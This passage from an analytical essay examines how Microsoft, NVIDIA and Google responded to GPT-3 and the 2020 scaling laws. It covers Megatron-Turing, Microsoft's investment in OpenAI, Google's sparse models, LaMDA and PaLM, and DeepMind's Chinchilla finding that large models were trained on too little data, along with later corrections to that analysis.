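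Under the trend that Brown and colleagues fitted, 2.7 times the compute should lower the loss by about 5%. When given examples, Megatron-Turing answered a slightly higher percentage of questions correctly than GPT-3 on most tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4 | 87.2 | Not given |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
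| Choosing the likely next event (HellaSwag) | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 82.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| School reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
| Whether one statement follows from another (ANLI) | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |

Gopher scored 72% on the school reading test with a different style of prompt, so prompt style may have affected scores more than the extra parameters did. People who doubted in 2020 that larger models were worth the money would have found little reason here to change their minds.

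### Where the twenty months went

The computing took less than two of the twenty months. Much of the rest probably went into software and hardware. NVIDIA's 2019 cluster and the one in the ZeRO tests both ran at about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken eight months, and training Megatron-Turing nearly 22. Selene was about 19 times as fast, even with only half its chips in use. OpenAI had not released its training software, so the two companies had to develop their own. Narayanan and colleagues did not publish the combined method until April 2021.

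But the companies also chose to make Megatron-Turing far larger than Turing-NLG, with 31 times as many parameters. A copy of GPT-3 would have been much easier. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that 1,024 A100s could train one in 34 days. One guess is that NVIDIA wanted the largest model yet because it would advertise the company's chips better than a second GPT-3. Microsoft had less reason to hurry, because it already had rights to GPT-3.

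### What Microsoft thought OpenAI was worth

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the case has made many of Microsoft's internal emails public. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims.

In 2016 Microsoft agreed to supply OpenAI with $60 million of computing for $10 million. According to Quartz (2026), Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the company expected promotional benefits in return. OpenAI used up the computing in half the planned three years. In August 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked for far more to train a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2. He put the cost at about $300 million at list prices and said OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

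According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, the cloud executive Jason Zander calculated that the deal would lose Microsoft about $150 million and called it a "non-starter". Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, but the Xbox team would not cover the $35–50 million it required. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained in January 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

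Nadella was less dismissive. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes him as writing that he couldn't tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft, but that OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams or its other customers. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and produce "some big new innovation" there. Microsoft turned the request down anyway, and OpenAI went to Google for the computing it needed for Dota.

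The executives' caution looks reasonable. They wrote down the cost, the benefits they expected and the risk of refusing. They were judging a game-playing project, months before GPT-1 gave anyone a reason to spend heavily on language models. The emails show that Microsoft doubted OpenAI's value, but not that it had considered and rejected scaling language models.

### Scott's email and the first billion

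Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in partly redacted form in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) described it as the message that set off Microsoft's investment in AI. In it, Scott admits that he had been wrong to dismiss the other labs' game-playing systems. Those labs had used the computing infrastructure built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

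Scott's example was BERT-Large, Google's 340-million-parameter language model. Microsoft had the design but needed about six months to train its own version, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". OpenAI estimated that training BERT-Large took about one six-hundredth as much compute as training GPT-3, so the problem can't have been a shortage of chips. Scott wrote that Microsoft's core deep learning teams were very small, had constrained ambitions, and would need time to learn even with more resources. He judged the company "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Meanwhile, Google was using BERT-like models to improve its search results.

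Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal and why Microsoft's infrastructure staff would then have to deliver. Gates preferred to build the technology in-house. In an interview reported by Fortune, Nadella recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". In July 2019 Microsoft committed $1 billion in exchange for a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing. Hood expected any real profit to come from OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud.

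Eight months after Scott's email, Microsoft announced a model 50 times the size of BERT-Large. Either Scott had been too pessimistic or the company learned quickly once its leaders cared. In both cases, low ambition seems to have held Microsoft back more than any technical barrier did, so its earlier slowness looks more like inertia than caution. However, Scott had a reason to make the gap sound alarming, because he was arguing for a large investment.

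### Whether buying access was a slow response

In September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model. This was before DeepMind had trained Gopher and more than a year before Megatron-Turing. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI six months before OpenAI published the scaling laws, so the investment can't count as a response to them. Nadella testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on Transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. But he was recalling this after ChatGPT's success, and in his email Scott dwelt on Google's lead, not on any scaling trend.

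The deal may even have slowed Microsoft's work on its own models. GeekWire reported that Nadella said in court in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. He was describing the partnership as a whole, so his account may fit later years better than 2020. Still, Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with the cluster for GPT-3, while Megatron-Turing ran on NVIDIA's machine.

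Paying the leader is a quick and sensible response for a company that wants to use the best language model. Microsoft's billion dollars was about 80 times Cottier's estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run, but it also bought a claim on later models and a large cloud customer. By early 2023 Microsoft was projecting a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion, although Nadella testified that the return could as easily have been zero.

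Buying access did much less for competition, because it left the industry with the same number of organisations able to build such a model and made one of the richest of them dependent on another. Nadella worried about this dependence, writing in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was recalling how IBM had once relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers. Microsoft was the fastest of the large companies to get access to such a model, but it took up to 17 months to build a rival to GPT-3 and needed NVIDIA's help.

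## Google: sparse models, LaMDA and PaLM

Google's delay is the hardest to attribute to a lack of resources. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, and the company had its own chips (TPUs) and data centres. It was also training large language models before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Yet excluding DeepMind, which ran its own projects, Google published no dense model larger than GPT-3 until PaLM in April 2022, 22 months after the GPT-3 paper.

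### What Google trained in 2019 and 2020

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) compared four large Google models with GPT-3. Most of the team worked at Google, so they could measure the company's training runs directly.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Used for each token | Final run | Chips | Days | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
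| T5 | Dense | 11 billion | All | September 2019 | 512 | 20 | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Meena | Dense | 2.6 billion | All | December 2019 | 1,024 | 30 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| GShard | Sparse | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | April 2020 | 1,024 | 3 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Switch-C | Sparse | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | October 2020 | 1,024 | 27 | 8.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | Dense | 175 billion | All | 2019 or 2020 | 10,000 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

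The four Google runs together used about 80% as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The run that used the most compute trained the smallest of the four models.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google researchers developed T5. They tested different network designs, training objectives and text collections on dozens of tasks, then combined what they had learned with a larger model and more text. Google released the models, data and code.

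In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained the chatbot Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, going through the data 164 times. The model filled most of each processor core's memory, leaving room for only eight training examples, so a much larger model would have had to be split among cores. The run passes the compute threshold for a GPT-3-class model, but Meena doesn't qualify because they trained it repeatedly on a small dataset instead of following the scaling laws.

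Google announced Meena five days after OpenAI published its scaling laws. By OpenAI's formula, the best model size for Meena's compute was roughly 140 to 240 billion parameters. Four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google had already used a third as much compute on Meena, a single dense language model. Nearly all of that compute went to repeated passes over the same training data.

Adiwardana and colleagues had asked whether enlarging a chatbot and its training data would be enough for good conversation, or whether it also needed hand-built components. They had human raters judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the percentages of replies that met each criterion. The basic model scored 72%, and a version with filtering and better selection of replies scored 79%. People scored 86%, and the best of the other chatbots scored 56%.

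Google researchers compared versions of the chatbot Meena and found that human ratings rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. The loss explained 93% of the variation in ratings. The researchers concluded that human-level scores might be within reach if they could lower the loss further, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

In early 2020, Google's researchers had just shown that a lower loss went with more sensible and specific replies in conversation. This gave Google a reason most of its rivals lacked to try a larger model. It also weakened one of the better reasons for waiting, since other labs could fairly say at the time that nobody had shown what a lower loss was worth. The evidence was narrow, however, because a reply can be sensible and specific without being true or useful.

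### More parameters without more compute

Google's main response to the scaling laws was to build sparse models, which it had started doing before GPT-3. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, and others at Google had used a mixture of experts in language models in 2017, and GShard, a system for translating among 100 languages, finished its training run a month before the GPT-3 paper. *GShard* (2020) cites both Baidu's 2017 study and its 2019 follow-up, so at least some Google researchers knew the early scaling results.

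Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, explained the reasoning behind sparse models most clearly. They cited OpenAI's finding that larger models learn more from each token and wrote that, "heeding these results", they would increase the number of parameters while holding the computation per token constant. OpenAI's larger dense models also did more computation on every token, so its parameter law could not separate the effect of adding parameters from the effect of adding computation. If much of the gain came from the parameters themselves, a lab could get most of the benefit of scale with a fraction of the computation.

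In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. Fedus and colleagues replaced some of these blocks with a set of alternatives, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. The router gives each expert i a score hᵢ for the token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ)

The router sends the token only to the expert with the highest probability, pᵢ, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by pᵢ. Because pᵢ affects the result, training can adjust the router along with the rest of the model.

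A router can easily settle on a few favourite experts and leave the rest idle. To prevent this, the team added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = 0.01 × N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The penalty is lowest when tokens are spread evenly across the experts. Each expert also has a fixed capacity. Tokens beyond that capacity skip the layer, but these were usually fewer than 1% of the total.

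The team compared sparse Switch models with dense T5 models that did the same amount of calculation per token. Each Switch model had about 35 times as many parameters as its T5 counterpart. The losses below are for predicting hidden words in a text, so they can't be compared with GPT-3's.

| Dense model | Its parameters | Dense loss (nats) | Sparse loss (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
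| T5-Base | 0.2 billion | 1.556 | 1.306 | 0.250 |
| T5-Large | 0.7 billion | 1.350 | 1.177 | 0.173 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 1.095 | 1.008 | 0.087 |

In another test, a sparse model with 64 experts reached T5-Base's loss in a seventh of the time T5-Base took on the same chips. It also reached T5-Large's loss 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, although that model did 3.5 times as much calculation per token.

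The advantage shrank as the models grew. Fedus and colleagues noted that T5-XXL had trained on text that was easier to predict because it contained duplicated passages, so the last difference, 0.087 nats, is probably an underestimate. Even that difference was valuable, since doubling T5-XXL's training from 250,000 to 500,000 steps had lowered its loss by only 0.052 nats.

The lower loss didn't always produce better answers. After further training on specific tasks, Switch-XXL, the largest model that matched T5-XXL's computation, answered 47.5% of TriviaQA's quiz questions correctly, against 42.9% for T5-XXL. But on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 87.5 against T5's 89.3. Switch-XXL had been trained on only half as much text as T5-XXL, because training was sometimes unstable and the team didn't finish the planned run. Sparse models seemed better at storing facts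 than at reasoning, though Switch-XXL set a record on one difficult test of inference.

Switch-C finished training about nine months after OpenAI's scaling paper and five months after GPT-3's, so Google was not slow to act on scaling. But the run used only a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Google's researchers also trained Switch further on each task before testing it, so they could not tell whether it would learn from a few examples in a prompt, the ability that had made GPT-3 interesting.

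### GLaM, and what the savings consisted of

Google announced GLaM in December 2021. The model has 1.2 trillion parameters, but it sends each token to only two of 64 experts and so uses 96.6 billion parameters per token (Du, Huang and colleagues, *GLaM*, 2021). Google compared it with GPT-3 on 29 of the tasks OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, no examples in the prompt | 56.9 | 62.7 |
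| Average score, one example | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Average score, several examples | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| Operations to process one token | 350 billion | 180 billion |
| Energy used in training | 1,287 MWh | 456 MWh |

The saving in energy makes GLaM look like a much smaller investment than GPT-3, but it was not. It trained on about 600 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 96.6 billion × 600 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

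or slightly more than GPT-3. The energy saving in the table therefore came from newer chips and better software and data centres, not from less computation.

An earlier checkpoint of GLaM provides better evidence for sparsity. Training it on 280 billion tokens took about half of GPT-3's training compute and a sixth of the energy, yet it clearly beat GPT-3 in four of six comparisons. Lower compute accounts for roughly a factor of two in the energy saving, and better hardware and software for roughly a factor of three.

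Some of that factor of two probably came from the training text. Du and colleagues had filtered their web pages with a program trained to recognise good writing, and when they trained a smaller GLaM on unfiltered pages, its scores fell. Their own dense models, trained on the same data, allow a fairer comparison. Sparse and dense models with similar computation per token did about equally well at small sizes, but the sparse ones did better at larger sizes, and their lead grew with further training. This is encouraging for the sparse approach, although the Switch results had shown the gap in loss getting smaller.

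Sparse models could also be cheaper to run, which mattered greatly to Google because it wanted to put language models into products with enormous numbers of users. Patterson and colleagues cited an NVIDIA estimate that running trained models accounts for 80–90% of machine learning work. Suppose a company spends 10 units of energy on training and 90 on answering users. A model that uses twice as much energy to train but 20% less to run would lower the total from 100 units to 92.

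But a sparse model has to keep all its parameters in memory, including those it doesn't use for a given token. At two bytes per parameter, GLaM would need 30 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte chips, while GPT-3 would need five. Heavy traffic keeps the chips busy, so the lower computation per token saves money, but Du and colleagues acknowledged that a sparse model can cost more to serve when traffic is low.

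The concern with efficiency extended to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work. He co-wrote the carbon study, which calculated that GShard had needed about 45 times less processor time than GPT-3. That comparison overstates the advantage of sparse models, because GShard only translated text. Still, Google had published reasons for preferring sparse models and measurements to support them, so it seems to have chosen them deliberately rather than neglected the scaling laws. It had not tested that choice against GPT-3 until GLaM.

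### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Google announced Meena on its research blog in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), but did not let the public talk to it. Google said it was working on safety and bias and, because of those problems, was "not currently releasing an external research demo" (quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, 2020). It was still deciding whether to release the trained model.

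VentureBeat's *With Google's Meena, are AI assistants about to get a lot smarter* reported that a release might come within months. VentureBeat inferred that Google did not want its brand connected with an online demonstration, and noted that even a plain "yes" or "no" can be a terrible answer in the wrong context. Safety and reputation are hard to separate here, because an offensive reply could hurt the reader and also embarrass a company whose main business depended on people trusting its answers.

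Google announced LaMDA, the next step in the same line of work, in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. It released sample conversations but gave the public no access. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), LaMDA was trained on 1.56 trillion words of text, including many dialogues. The developers had its replies labelled for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting, whether they broke a safety policy, and whether outside sources supported them. LaMDA could also consult external tools for information that its parameters did not contain. Google was now researching the problems it had given as reasons for withholding Meena.

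LaMDA, a dense model with 137 billion parameters, also complicates the claim that Google took almost two years to match GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens, which implies 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while Thoppilan and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, give about 3.6 × 10²³. Either figure puts the model in the same class as GPT-3. Google gave no size when it demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, so that model may have been smaller than the one in the paper eight months later. If they were the same model, Google's training lag was at most a year, about the same as Naver's and AI21's.

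### PaLM

In April 2022 Google returned to dense models on a scale nobody had matched. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Transformer with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, a balance that Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown to be wasteful. Sharan Narang, from Baidu's 2017 team, was the paper's second author. The training compute was

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

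or eight times GPT-3's and about three times Megatron-Turing's. By the trend that Brown and colleagues fitted, eight times the compute should lower the loss by about 10%.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, in two clusters of 3,072 that each held a full copy of the model. It did not arrange the chips in each cluster as a pipeline, which avoided the idle time that had slowed Megatron-Turing. The chips did useful calculations at 46% of their top speed, compared with about 30% for Megatron-Turing. OpenAI had reached about 20% with GPT-3, based on the speeds that Patterson and colleagues list.

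At that rate, the computation alone would have taken about 38 days. The run took 64, partly because Google used only half the chips for two weeks, and partly because of interruptions and repeated steps. The loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and skipped a few hundred batches of text.

PaLM beat the best earlier results from large language models on 28 of 29 English tasks when its prompts included examples. On a set of school arithmetic problems, it solved 58% when the examples showed worked solutions and a calculator did the arithmetic. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that had trained on thousands of such problems and used a second model to check its answers. Without worked solutions in the prompt, PaLM solved only 17%. Gopher's developers had doubted that scale alone would bring mathematical reasoning, and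 PaLM's results partly support them, since its score depended so heavily on whether the prompt included worked solutions.

Google did not publish PaLM's training dates. Given its length, the training run must have begun by the end of January 2022, and an employee of an AI company told Cottier that Google had probably delayed publication by a couple of months. If testing and writing took another month or so, training ended around the turn of the year, which gives a training lag of about 19 months. Hardware explains some of the lag. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that Google was still installing TPU v4 chips, so Google could hardly have trained PaLM as it was built much earlier.

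### What Brin and Turc remember

In December 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience at Stanford that the company had "for sure messed up". According to the event transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google "underinvested" after publishing the Transformer paper, did not take the work seriously enough and did not necessarily invest in scaling up the compute. He also said Google was "too scared" to bring the technology to people "because chatbots say dumb things".

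Of the two failings Brin describes, underinvestment would delay the training of a large model, while fear of a chatbot's mistakes would delay its release. The Meena announcement supports his account of release, since Google gave safety as its reason for withholding the model, but it doesn't explain why Google had no larger model to withhold. The two failings may still have been connected, because a research team finds it harder to justify an expensive training run when the company is unlikely to sell or even show the result.

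Brin's memory of the research side deserves less weight, because he was away from daily work for most of the period between the scaling laws and PaLM, and he spoke after ChatGPT had surprised Google. *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he retired in 2019 and was back at work in a big way by 2023. He also told the same audience that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling to the past decade's progress, and called extra compute the "dessert" after the main course. By that standard, Google's work on sparse models was not a distraction.

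Iulia Turc, who worked on language models as an engineer at Google, told Cottier that she did not find GPT-3 surprising, though she thought it was "impressive from an engineering point of view". She said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Another researcher told Cottier that models had been getting larger and better every few months, but that not everyone could see that scale was the main reason.

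If Turc is right, at least some people at Google already expected larger models to work, and the company chose other priorities. She does not say who set those priorities or whether anyone proposed a model of GPT-3's size. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up Google's work on large language models by about six months, the same as for DeepMind.

Google could have afforded to train such a model in 2020. At the speed they reached with Meena, the same 1,024 chips could have done GPT-3's computation in 84 days. Splitting a much larger model among them would have required more software and probably slowed them down, but DeepMind did this for Gopher on the same kind of chip by the end of 2020. A dense model of that size would also have given the researchers working on sparse models the comparison they needed. Google's good reasons for preferring sparse models don't explain why it waited so long to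 test a large dense one.

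## The 2022 finding that large models had too little data

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the largest language models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind team concluded that both should grow by about the same factor, or about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

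### Three ways to find the best balance

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and amount of training data.

For one method, the researchers trained models of each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and number of training tokens.

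In another experiment, the DeepMind researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that every run used the same amount of compute. On a graph of loss against model size, each budget produced a valley, with the best model size at the bottom. Smaller models lacked the capacity to learn much, and larger ones had too little text.

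Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The formula yields the best balance with a little calculus. When compute is fixed, enlarging the model means using less text, so the middle term falls and the last term rises. The best split is where a small change in N makes no difference to the total, which happens when

0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28

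Since D = C / 6N, this makes the best N grow as C to the power 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45. The unrounded exponents give 0.46.

| Method | Power of compute for model size | Power of compute for data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest points on the training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

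If both powers are 0.5, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. Based on the training curves, the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, on 3.7 trillion. The team repeated the fixed-compute method on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and found powers of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size, so the result didn't depend on DeepMind's own text.

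The gap between the model sizes recommended in 2020 and 2022 widens as compute grows. For 10²¹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's compute, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 laws and 2.9 billion under their own. Scaling these sizes up to Gopher's compute, with size growing as compute to the power of 0.73 and 0.50 respectively, gives about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters. The ratio between the two sizes thus grows from 1.6 to 7.

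### Chinchilla against Gopher

The team tested their prediction at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Using three methods, they had estimated that the best model for that much compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many.

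| Test (per cent correct) | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 57 exam subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Average of 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| High-school reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| High-school mathematics | 23.7 | 31.9 |
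| College mathematics | 37.0 | 32.0 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and worse in four. Its average score also exceeded the 63% that forecasters had predicted for June 2023. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it took much less computing power to run and to adapt to particular tasks.

The comparison with Gopher was not perfectly controlled. The team trained Chinchilla with an improved algorithm and kept a more precise copy of its parameters, which avoided the rounding problem that had harmed Gopher. These two changes alone clearly lowered the loss in a test with 680 million parameters. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues advised caution about its scores for predicting text.

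These differences probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. Its loss on general web pages was 3.5% lower than Gopher's. The published formula predicts a gap of about 2.8% from the change in balance between model size and data, and a later correction predicts only 1.3%. The team had only two models of this size to compare, and none in between.

A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. The team trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, using the same batch size and learning rates. One had 4.7 billion parameters, the optimal size under the 2020 laws, and the other had 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

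Chinchilla answered 7.6 percentage points more of the exam questions correctly than a model whose loss was only a few per cent higher. This suggests that a small fall in loss can make a real difference to performance, which sceptics of scaling had reasonably doubted in 2020.

### How much compute the imbalance wasted

The formula can show how small a budget would have matched GPT-3, but the published version contains errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts. When they fitted the formula again, they got different constants:

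L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. DeepMind's team had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The team's fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. One clue was that the published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

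The error did not affect the other two methods or Chinchilla's success. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the team's other results. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

To find the smallest budget that matches GPT-3, first put its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into the published formula:

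L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

The shortage of text adds four times as much to the loss as the limited size of the model does. A well-balanced model must reach the same total of 0.312 above the floor, but the balance condition splits this into 0.141 for size and 0.171 for data. Solving each term separately gives a model of 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

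6 × 15 billion × 1.18 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a third of GPT-3's. The table gives the same calculation for both models with both sets of constants.

| | GPT-3, published fit | GPT-3, corrected fit | Megatron-Turing, published fit | Megatron-Turing, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss (nats) | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Parameters of the balanced model | 15 billion | 41 billion | 17 billion | 51 billion |
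| Tokens for the balanced model | 1.2 trillion | 780 billion | 1.3 trillion | 950 billion |
| Compute for the balanced model (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Saving in compute | 3.0 times | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 2.9 times |

Just restoring the digits that the DeepMind team rounded off reduces the savings from 3.0 and 6.3 times to 2.4 and 4.9 times. The corrected fit is the most credible because it agrees with the other two methods and with the balance that worked for Chinchilla.

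The phrase "far too little data" fairly describes the token counts. By the corrected fit, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model of about 53 billion parameters trained on 990 billion tokens, more than three times the text OpenAI used. The best use of Megatron-Turing's compute would have been a model of 89 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, six times the text Microsoft and NVIDIA used.

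But the phrase makes the waste in training sound larger than it was. If GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, as Cottier estimates, a balanced model would have matched it for about $7.3 million. With the same budget, a balanced model would have lowered the loss by only 0.016 nats, less than 1%. Megatron-Turing's imbalance was more wasteful. Both fits predict almost the same loss for it as for GPT-3, although it used 2.7 times the compute, which may be why its scores were only slightly better than GPT-3's.

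The waste was greater once a model was in use, because the compute needed to process each token rises with the number of parameters. A model equal to GPT-3 would have had 41 billion parameters and needed less than a quarter as much compute to run.

These figures are approximate because they come from a formula fitted to DeepMind's text and to models of at most 16 billion parameters. The formula also fits badly when a model has very little text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were much higher than those of similar runs. Megatron-Turing had 0.5 tokens per parameter, so its true waste may have been greater.

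Other estimates of the saving are of the same order. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving from exactly following the 2020 laws to following the 2022 ones saves a factor of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at PaLM's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a saving that grows with scale but stays below a factor of ten over much of the range developers use.

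### Why the 2020 advice was off

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the run ends. This decline reduces the loss, but only if it is timed to finish with the run.

The OpenAI team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, with the rate declining over about 130 billion tokens, and had measured losses during training. After 10 billion tokens the rate had barely begun to decline, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made training on less text look worse than it was and contributed to the advice to favour larger models.

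Their explanation was plausible, but two later studies found that it accounts for little of the discrepancy. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to how the OpenAI team had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Pearce and Song fitted the relation between the two counts as

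total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embeddings. In a model with N = 1 million, embeddings make up 83% of the total. At 10 million they make up half, at 1 billion less than 5%, and at GPT-3's size about 0.15%. Leaving them out therefore shrinks the small models on the graph far more than the large ones, and the best size appears to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

To see whether this was enough to explain the disagreement, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in OpenAI's range of sizes. When they analysed the curves without counting embeddings, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. OpenAI had found 0.73. They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters and got exponents of 0.49 with all parameters counted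 and 0.74 without the embeddings.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's procedure on models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected it one step at a time. It started from OpenAI's raw result, a power of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted to 0.73 by estimating the effect of smaller batches. The table gives the results for text from web pages.

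| Step | Power of compute for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure | 0.84 |
| Count the work of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model, with no decline | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. This overlaps with the error that Pearce and Song found, because OpenAI's models used the same parameters for the embeddings and the output layer.

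The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for models of every size. For the smallest models, that was about as long as the optimal training run, or longer. Completing the warm-up required training them on extra text, so small compute budgets seemed to need a lot of data. As the budget grew, the need for data then seemed to rise slowly, and the rest of the added compute seemed to belong in larger models.

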